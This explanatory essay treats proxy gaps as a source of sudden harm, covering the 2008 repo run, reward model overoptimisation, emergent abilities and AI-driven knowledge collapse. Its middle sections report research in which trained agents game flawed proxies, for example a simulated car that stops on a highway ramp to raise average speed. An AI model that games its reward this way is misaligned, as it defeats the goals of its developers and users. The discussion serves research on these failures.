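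Gorton and Metrick argue that the crisis was a run on repo. In their data, the average haircut on collateral other than US government bonds rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. They put the size of the repo market at roughly $10 trillion, though there are no complete official figures. In a market of that size, an average haircut of 20% leaves banks $2 trillion short. Banks then have to sell bonds, which lowers bond prices and makes lenders more nervous.

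In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020), lenders of this kind normally have good reason not to inspect the collateral. A simple case from the same economists' review of the evidence, *The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2019), shows why. A lender advances an amount L against collateral that will turn out worthless with probability q. Finding out beforehand would save the lender qL on average, and an inspection costs γ. Nobody inspects as long as

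qL < γ

Suppose the loan is $1 million and an inspection costs $5,000. If q is 0.1%, an inspection saves $1,000 on average and isn't worth it. If bad news raises q to 1%, an inspection saves $10,000 on average, and lenders who can inspect have a reason to. To make inspection pointless again, lenders have to cut the loan to γ/q, which is $500,000. This is why they demand a larger haircut instead of just charging more interest.

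In this example, lending doesn't change as q rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, but it halves as q rises from 0.5% to 1%. For lending to stop altogether, lenders must also fear that others know more than they do. Few lenders had learned how to value bonds backed by subprime mortgages. A lender who can't tell good bonds from bad ones, but suspects that someone else can, may sensibly refuse them all for fear of being left with the bad ones.

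Some historical evidence supports the idea of a threshold. Dang and colleagues describe Gorton's 1988 study of the United States between 1863 and 1914, when there were five major banking panics. Gorton found that panics occurred whenever unexpected news of a coming recession exceeded a certain level, and never otherwise. Five panics is a small sample, though, and it is easier to find such a level afterwards than to use one to predict the next panic.

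Doubt doesn't always spread to every borrower. Dang and colleagues also discuss a study of European banks' short-term certificates of deposit from 2008 to 2014. Lenders stopped funding particular banks, which tended to be those whose performance was about to get worse, but the market as a whole never froze.

The importance of the repo run remains disputed. ICMA, a trade association for the bond and repo markets, says the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model is fundamentally flawed. *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018) acknowledges that the question is unsettled, because detailed data on the amounts of repo lending don't exist. As indirect evidence, it shows that the haircut on a type of collateral was related to how likely banks were to use it to get emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. There is more direct evidence of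 a run on asset-backed commercial paper, another kind of short-term debt that relied on securitised loans. That market shrank from $1.2 trillion to about $420 billion in a short time.

### Harm from the loans and harm from the discovery

Families lost their homes and investors lost money because borrowers could not repay the bad loans. This would have happened even if short-term lenders had stayed calm. The run did further harm by cutting off money for banks and for loans unrelated to subprime mortgages.

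Gorton and Metrick tried to tell these apart using prices for 392 securitised bonds and related assets, many backed by student loans, credit-card debt and the like. They compared these prices with an index of subprime bonds and with the extra interest that banks charged for lending to each other, a sign of how much they feared other banks would fail. The subprime index began to fall in early 2007, and the extra interest jumped in August. Prices of the bonds without subprime loans moved with the extra interest, not with the subprime index. If bad mortgages had been the only problem, there would have been little reason for student-loan bonds to lose value.

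Gorton and Metrick claim only a correlation. A looming recession could have made student loans riskier and banks shakier at the same time, without any run. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the harm came from the discovery of the gap, and so depended on what lenders believed as well as on how bad the loans were.

The remedies for the two kinds of harm can conflict. Checking borrowers properly in 2003 would have reduced bad loans, but once a run has started, publishing more information can make it worse. Dang and colleagues point out that the Federal Reserve kept the names of its emergency borrowers secret for this reason. Deposit insurance also prevents runs by removing depositors' reason to examine their bank.

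But the same lack of inspection lets the gap grow. In Gorton and Ordonez's *Collateral Crises*, lending without inspection raises output for a while because firms with poor collateral can borrow too. Meanwhile, information about borrowers decays, until a small shock can make lenders start checking again. A government that protects short-term lenders from runs therefore has to make sure somebody else checks the loans.

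## AI systems trained on imperfect measures of success

The models used to predict defaults during the mortgage boom became less accurate as lenders started making different loans. AI developers have a similar problem when they train a system on an automatic estimate of what people want, because training changes the behaviour that the estimate is used to score. Unlike bankers or fishery managers, they can repeat the training many times and vary one thing at a time.

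### Reward models

It's hard to write a formula for how helpful an answer is, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and produces a score. Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the language model so it gives high-scoring answers more often.

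The score is a proxy for how good people would find the answer. The proxy gap is the difference between the quality the score indicates and the real quality, on a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to explain how the gap can widen. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that a longer answer is a better one. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers much longer than any in the comparisons, and at some point the extra length stops helping.

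### A true score that peaks and falls

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 language models to get high scores from the smaller models.

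They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. For each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become. The average is the KL divergence, and d is its square root. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 6 and a d of about 2.4. Counted from zero at the start, the true score followed these curves:

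best-of-n sampling: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces them. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall smoothly, while the proxy score keeps rising. The true score returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak with best-of-n sampling, and at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak with reinforcement learning.

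The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and this improvement was also smooth. A language model five times as large peaked at almost the same distance, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

These experiments are several years old, and Gao and colleagues noted two limits. They used a gold model in place of human judges, so the results leave out any errors people make in judging answers. Their language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold for models that could.

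Later work has extended the curves to other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper's true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to measure the true score, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded how high the true score got before it stopped rising. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), even when about a third of the labels were wrong. More data therefore postpones overoptimisation, but with rapidly diminishing returns. In their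 theory, the KL divergence that developers can safely use grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to it, whether developers go from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 1 million to 10 million.

### A smooth gap and a sudden failure

In an invented example, the proxy score is d and the true score is d(1 − 0.1d). The gap between them is then 0.1d².

| Proxy score | True score | Gap |
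|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | −1.1 | 12.1 |

These columns all change gradually. If a service works as long as the true score is at least zero and fails completely below that, it fails as d passes 10, and the whole jump comes from the damage function. A developer who watched the proxy score would have seen steady improvement up to that moment, and one who only checked whether the service worked would have seen no problem. Someone who measured the true score would have seen it start to fall at d = 5, halfway to the failure.

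In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that pace, the developer in the example would have as long to react after the peak as training took to reach it.

The threshold in this example is an assumption, since the experiments didn't include a service that could fail. A value below zero does mean that the optimised model is worse than the one the developers started with. But if users leave one by one as the answers get worse, the harm will be about as gradual as the curve.

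### Goods that the proxy leaves out

A reward model is meant to cover everything that people like about an answer, but many proxies leave out some of what matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens if a system optimises such a proxy for long enough. In their model, people care about several goods that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of those goods. The system can therefore increase the proxy by taking resources away from the others.

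Suppose the quantities of two goods, x and y, always add up to 10, and welfare is ln x + ln y. The proxy counts only x, and the system moves one unit a year from y to x.

| Year | x | y | Welfare | Loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.58 |
| Just before 5 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 4.50 |

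Cutting y from 5 to 1 causes about 1.0 units of harm over four years, while cutting it from 1 to 0.01 causes 4.5 units in less than one year. The gap, which is the missing amount of y, grows at a constant rate, but the harm speeds up because each unit of y matters more as y becomes scarce. The damage function keeps getting steeper as y approaches zero, with no threshold at any particular value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes welfare below any level one cares to name:

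- For every level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted good can fall low enough.

The example satisfies both conditions if y can get arbitrarily close to zero. If a law kept y at 1 or more, the second condition would fail and the loss would stop at about 1.0. If welfare were x + y, the first condition would fail, because the system could keep trading one good for the other without harm. Diminishing returns to each good are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions about how the goods combine.

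The theorem also assumes that the system gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score, and it doesn't predict when the harm will occur. It therefore supports the claim that optimising an incomplete proxy can end very badly, but it doesn't show that the harm will be sudden. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement makes people better off at first, but the losses from neglecting content diversity and community well-being later outweigh the gains.

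Welfare can't fall this way if the system keeps the omitted goods constant, but that is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. People can also keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. In the model, this works if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react.

### When the gap itself jumps

In some trained systems, the gap widens suddenly, unlike the smooth growth described so far. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for success in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

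In one traffic task, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small agents merged and slightly slowed the other cars. Larger agents stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars can travel at 30 metres a second if the agent doesn't merge, but all 21 travel at 25 if it does. Stopping then raises the average speed from 25 to about 28.6, but the agent's own passengers never arrive. The switch in strategy suddenly widens the gap between the commute that the average speed suggests and the real one, so harm can jump here even without a steep damage function.

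These jumps occurred between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they show what might happen when a developer replaces a model with a larger one. Pan and colleagues tested a limited number of sizes, so a steep but gradual change between two of them would look like a jump. Whether the larger agent in the COVID task did any harm is debatable. It imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly because the true objective included the political damage from restricting people before many were visibly ill.

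Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation of why the true reward can start to fall as the proxy is optimized. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. In a small simulated world, all the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase in a fixed direction through this shape.

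Training follows the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward also rises at first. When the path reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The true reward can therefore switch from rising to falling at once, though its value doesn't jump.

A small change in the proxy can also make a system switch to a much worse plan. Suppose a system can choose plan A, with a true value of 10, or plan B, with a true value of 4, and the proxy rates A correctly but overrates B by e. As long as e is below 6, the system chooses A and the error does no harm. Once e passes 6, it chooses B and the true value drops from 10 to 4. The gap between the proxy and the true value of the chosen plan jumps from 0 to 6, even though the error in the proxy grew steadily.

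A small error in a proxy can be enough to cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, each trip takes 1,000 steps, and the proxy wrongly gives 5 points for every step spent in the intermediate state. Reaching the goal earns an average of about 0.1 points a step, so the agent scores far better on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

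Such turns are common but far from universal. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They also devised a rule for stopping training before the fall, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. Because it must prevent a fall for every possible true reward within that angle, it often stops training while the actual one is still rising.

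### The effect of rare, large errors

Optimisation can also go wrong because it selects for errors in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest M. They call it weak Goodhart when pushing M higher stops helping the goal, and strong Goodhart when it does damage. Assuming that the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are:

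- If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, the correlation between M and G among the top candidates disappears, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off, which is weak Goodhart.
- If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, G rises and then falls. This is strong Goodhart.

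As an example of the power law, suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error is at least 0.01, and the chance of an error above x is (0.01/x)^2.5.

| Keep candidates scoring above | Share kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.94 |
| 1.01 | 0.7% | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 0.02% | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.0015% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 0.64 |

A candidate can't score 1.5 on quality alone, so anyone who does has had a lucky error of at least 0.5. The higher the cut-off, the more luck matters and the less quality does. With an extreme cut-off, average quality returns to 0.5, as if someone had picked the candidates at random. Average quality falls quickly as the cut-off passes 1. But getting there means tightening the selection from one candidate in 150 to one in 66,000, so someone who did this step by step would see a gradual decline.

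Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure disappears. They call this the benign case. They also studied a case in which the largest errors mostly occur in the worst candidates. The average value of the goal then falls to its minimum, eventually in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where m is the cut-off and a larger b means that huge errors are rarer. Doubling the cut-off cuts the goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to a sixteenth if b is 5. The goal can therefore fall faster when large errors are rarer, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case.

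Nobody can tell which of these cases applies to a real AI system without knowing how its errors are distributed, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measuring that distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and therefore need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, curves fitted to mild optimisation predicted the results of much stronger optimisation. But the researchers had a true score to check against, whereas ordinary developers use a proxy because they lack one. Developers can still ask people to judge a sample of answers during training, which would probably reveal a smooth decline early enough to act. This would give much less warning of a sudden drop like those Pan and colleagues found, because the true score may look fine until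 the system switches strategy.

### Do AI abilities appear suddenly?

In the traffic task, the gap jumped once agents were capable enough to find a better way to game the proxy. So it matters whether abilities grow gradually or appear all at once. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities at which small language models do no better than chance, but models above a certain size do much better. They called these abilities "emergent".

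Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most sudden jumps in language models' measured abilities come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has 50 steps and is scored as a success only if every step is right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task |
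|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

When a task counts as a success only if all 50 steps are right, raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.4 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 24. This scoring rule has the same effect as a steep damage function. "Mirage" is a slightly misleading word for the resulting jump, because the model really does become useful within a narrow range of accuracy to someone who needs every step to be right. But the jump need not surprise anyone who has been measuring accuracy per step.

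Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems to test whether apparent jumps in GPT-3 models' abilities came from the scoring rule. As the models got larger, the share of entirely correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models got some answers entirely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

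Several replies have found sudden changes that remain even when the score can vary continuously. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and maths problems, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. On the two sets of exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, a continuous score, and found the same pattern.

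One continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Du and colleagues point out that the score can improve without any gain in ability. For example, a model that confidently picks one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score drops to 0.75, although it knows no more than before. This is a good reply to one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, which relied on the Brier score. Even so, Du and colleagues found that performance began to climb gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2.

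Studies of small models offer more evidence that jumps in ability are real. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that certain recall abilities appeared at about the same loss whatever the model's size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures shifted at the same time. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and changed only the random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. Two developers who each train one model with the same recipe could therefore get very different results, and an average over many runs would hide this.

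The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, still show jumps under other scoring rules. It also criticises a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below its cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

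*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The scoring rule probably explains most of the jumps in the original benchmarks, but the experiments on small models suggest that a few abilities do appear abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming a real jump, such as giving partial credit, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible improvement.

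## AI advice and the stock of human knowledge

AI advice can improve people's decisions today and still leave them with less reason to learn. A programmer who has an AI fix a bug in seconds doesn't need to work out what caused it or post the answer on a public forum, where others could learn from it.

In this case the proxy is the quality of today's decisions, and the neglected condition is the shared knowledge that people build up by learning. The proxy gap is how far that knowledge has fallen below what today's good decisions suggest. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a model in which shared knowledge can disappear altogether. (*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* had already used the phrase for a different worry, that AI systems favour answers near the middle of what people have written, so relying on them could narrow what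 people know.)

### Effort, advice and shared knowledge

Every decision in the model has a shared part and a personal part. For example, a doctor needs to know how a disease works, which is useful to all doctors, and what is wrong with a particular patient. People estimate both parts, and an estimate counts as right if it is close enough to the truth. Getting the personal part right has no value if the shared part is wrong.

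Each period runs as follows:

1. People decide how much effort to put into learning, which is costly.
2. Their effort gives them private information about their own situation. It also produces a little public information about the shared part.
3. AI gives each person advice about their own situation.
4. People combine what they know and make their decisions.
5. The community pools the public information and passes it on to the people of the next period.

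One person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect that person's own decisions, so people learn only to gain private information. AI advice gives them the same kind of information, so they learn less as the advice improves. More shared knowledge leads people to learn more, because it makes private information more useful. For example, a doctor who knows more about diseases in general gains more from examining a patient closely.

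The model measures accuracy as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If X is the precision of shared knowledge, then

next period's X = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + E))

Here E is the public information that people add, and Σ² is how far the truth moves between periods, for instance because new diseases appear. So shared knowledge goes out of date unless people keep learning.

In the simplest version, where each part of a decision is worthless without the other, people choose

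effort = (λ × G × g)^ε

G is the chance of getting the shared part right, and λ is how much private information a unit of effort provides. g is how much a little more precision would improve the chance of getting the personal part right, and it shrinks as AI advice gets better. The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort, or how strongly effort responds to its reward. Halving the reward halves effort if ε is 1, but cuts it to 1/32 of its original level if ε is 5.

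### Two steady states

Shared knowledge is in a steady state when people add information as fast as existing information goes out of date. Having no shared knowledge is always a steady state, because studying one's own situation is then pointless, so nobody learns anything.

Whether a small stock of knowledge, X, recovers or shrinks to zero depends on ε. When X is small, the information that goes out of date each period is roughly proportional to X². The chance of getting the shared part right is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than these losses as X falls, and a small enough stock shrinks to zero. If ε is below 4, any stock above zero recovers.

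When ε is above 4 and AI advice isn't too accurate, there are two stable steady states, one with a lot of shared knowledge and one with none, separated by an unstable level. More accurate advice lowers the high state and raises the unstable level. At a critical accuracy, the high state meets the unstable level and disappears, much as the stable fish stock did in the harvest model.

The table gives the long-run results for an invented community that starts in the high state. The elasticity is 5 and Σ² is 0.25. People have a precision of 1 on the personal part before they make any effort or get any advice. A unit of effort by everyone adds 3 to that precision and 4,000 to the precision of shared knowledge. Welfare is the share of decisions with both parts right, minus the cost of effort.

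| Precision of AI advice | Effort, compared with no AI | Shared part right | Personal part right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 72% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 95% | 79% | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 3% | 91% | 84% | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 0.6% | 82% | 87% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 58% | 89% | 0.51 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0 |

The high state disappears when the AI advice reaches a precision of about 1.51. At that point, people go from getting the shared part right 51% of the time to never getting it right. Advice of that precision would, on its own, be right about 78% of the time. Effort gives a much earlier warning than knowledge does. At a precision of 1.0, effort has already fallen by 97%, while people still get the shared part right 91% of the time.

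Welfare rises at first because better advice helps with the personal part and saves people effort. These gains shrink as the advice improves, because most personal errors are already gone, while the loss of shared knowledge does more harm as knowledge becomes scarce. In the example, welfare peaks at a precision a little below 1 and has fallen by a third before the high state disappears.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know about their own situation beforehand, welfare has a single peak as AI advice becomes more accurate. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice lowers welfare in the long run. They also show that when ε is below 4, welfare eventually declines smoothly towards zero as advice becomes ever more accurate, so its rise and fall don't depend on a tipping point.

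### A jump in the destination

The table shows a jump in the level that shared knowledge eventually reaches, but getting there takes a long time. Suppose the precision of AI advice in the example rises overnight from 1.0 to 1.6.

| Periods after the change | Shared part right | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 91% | 77% |
| 0 | 91% | 81% |
| 1 | 83% | 75% |
| 4 | 72% | 64% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% |
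| 20 | 52% | 47% |

Decisions improve at first because people still have the knowledge they inherited. Decisions then get worse, quickly in the first few periods and more slowly after that. A period has no fixed length in the model, but there is never a sudden fall after a long calm. Past the tipping point, knowledge will keep declining unless something else changes, which is serious but different from a sudden loss.

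Even below the tipping point, better advice makes shared knowledge more fragile. When the advice has a precision of 1.0, the community in the example recovers from a shock as long as people still get the shared part right more than about 5% of the time. At a precision of 1.5, that threshold rises to about 44%.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider adding noise to AI advice. If knowledge has fallen too far, regulators would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt the stock, and then allow it up to the accuracy that maximises welfare. Pooling knowledge better is a less drastic remedy and always raises welfare in the model, but it has a modest effect on the tipping point. Making the community in the example ten times larger raises the critical precision from 1.51 to about 2.2.

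### Assumptions behind the tipping point

The most important assumption is that effort responds very strongly to its reward. For ε to exceed 4, halving the reward for learning would have to cut effort by more than about 94%. That seems extreme for most professions. Medical students, for example, have to complete years of training whatever AI can do. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the model, says that AI erodes shared knowledge in such fields but doesn't eliminate it.

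*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured this elasticity and that it probably differs between fields. If so, fields would reach their tipping points at different times, and total knowledge could decline smoothly, just as average deaths can change smoothly across hospital wards with different thresholds.

The critical value of 4 also depends on how effort turns into public information. In one extension, public information grows with effort raised to a power β, and the critical elasticity becomes 4/β. If β is 0.5, cutting effort to a quarter only halves the public information people produce, and a collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

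In the basic model, AI advises people only about their own situation. Real AI systems also explain general facts and help people find what others have learned. Acemoglu and colleagues account for this by letting better AI increase the effective size of the community that shares knowledge. With an elasticity of 5, shared knowledge still vanishes as AI improves if each extra unit of precision multiplies that size by less than about 12.

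### Other models of lost skill

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, z, which people maintain by exploring and experimenting:

dz/dt = ηs·zᵞ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here, s is the amount of exploration, which falls as people rely more on AI. Exploration builds ability at rate η, and without it ability decays at rate ρ. Battu assumes γ is above 1, which makes a weak ability disproportionately hard to rebuild, for instance because the mentors have gone.

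In Battu's numerical example, η is 4, ρ is 1 and γ is 2, and exploration falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 at full use. Ability settles at 0.95 without AI and at 0.71 at half the maximum AI use. At 58% of the maximum, the high state disappears while ability is still 0.5, and ability then declines to zero. This sudden drop comes from the assumed value of γ. If γ were 1 and nothing else changed, ability would fall smoothly to 0.25 at full use.

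This loss could stay hidden because people with little adaptive ability may still do familiar work well. It can also be hard to reverse, since removing AI restores ability only if enough ability remains, though in Battu's example about 5% is enough. An AI system that asks users for their own diagnosis before answering may instead increase exploration and strengthen their ability.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people hand over tasks to AI and lose skills they no longer practise. They measure AI capability, K, as a fraction of expert human performance. As K rises above people's own capability, they hand over more tasks. Their capability then decays, so they hand over still more.

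| AI capability | Average human capability in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85, where the curve is steepest, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. The steep fall appears only when they simulate many people with random variation. In the equations without randomness, a fully skilled population that does everything itself remains stable until K reaches 1. In the simulation, chance pushes some people into dependence before then, so the average falls steeply but there is no single point at which everyone becomes dependent.

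Their evidence for the model doesn't test the threshold. They chose a separate rate of forgetting to match one observed decline in each of four fields, and almost any model of decay could be made to match in this way. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for how much people delegate. The fit was good with only three parameters, but the scores changed gradually and internet adoption is a poor proxy for the use of AI. By the researchers' own measure, which averages scores on four tests, GPT-4 had already passed 0.85 in March 2023, but such scores are weak evidence of how much of a job people can delegate.

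Lost skill can also cause harm in a model without a tipping point. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), AI helps workers at every skill level but can lower total productivity, because people who make less effort become less skilled. For example, if AI raises the output of skilled workers from 10 to 11 and of unskilled workers from 4 to 7, but the share of skilled workers falls from 80% to 20%, average output drops from 8.8 to 7.8.

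All these models calculate their critical accuracies and capabilities from equations whose main parameters nobody has measured. The models show how a threshold could arise, but they do not estimate where a real one would be.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The number has continued to fall.

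The comparison makes it fairly likely that ChatGPT caused much of the decline. This fits step two of the model, since programmers who solve problems privately no longer leave answers for others. But the number of questions measures how much people add to shared knowledge each month, and the existing answers remain. Some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, as Kallel and El Louadi note. People who save time on routine questions may also spend it on harder problems whose solutions they share.

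The speed of the fall isn't evidence of a threshold. ChatGPT became available on a single day, so a smooth response to AI could also have produced a quick drop.

### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

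The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. AI raised detection in randomised trials, so a rate this low may mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

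*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a prospective Norwegian study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
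|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors might have improved anyway, since the study lasted for years and they were still learning.

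Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If it does, that would be evidence against lasting dependence, at least after a fairly short exposure.

Other evidence on colonoscopy is also mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

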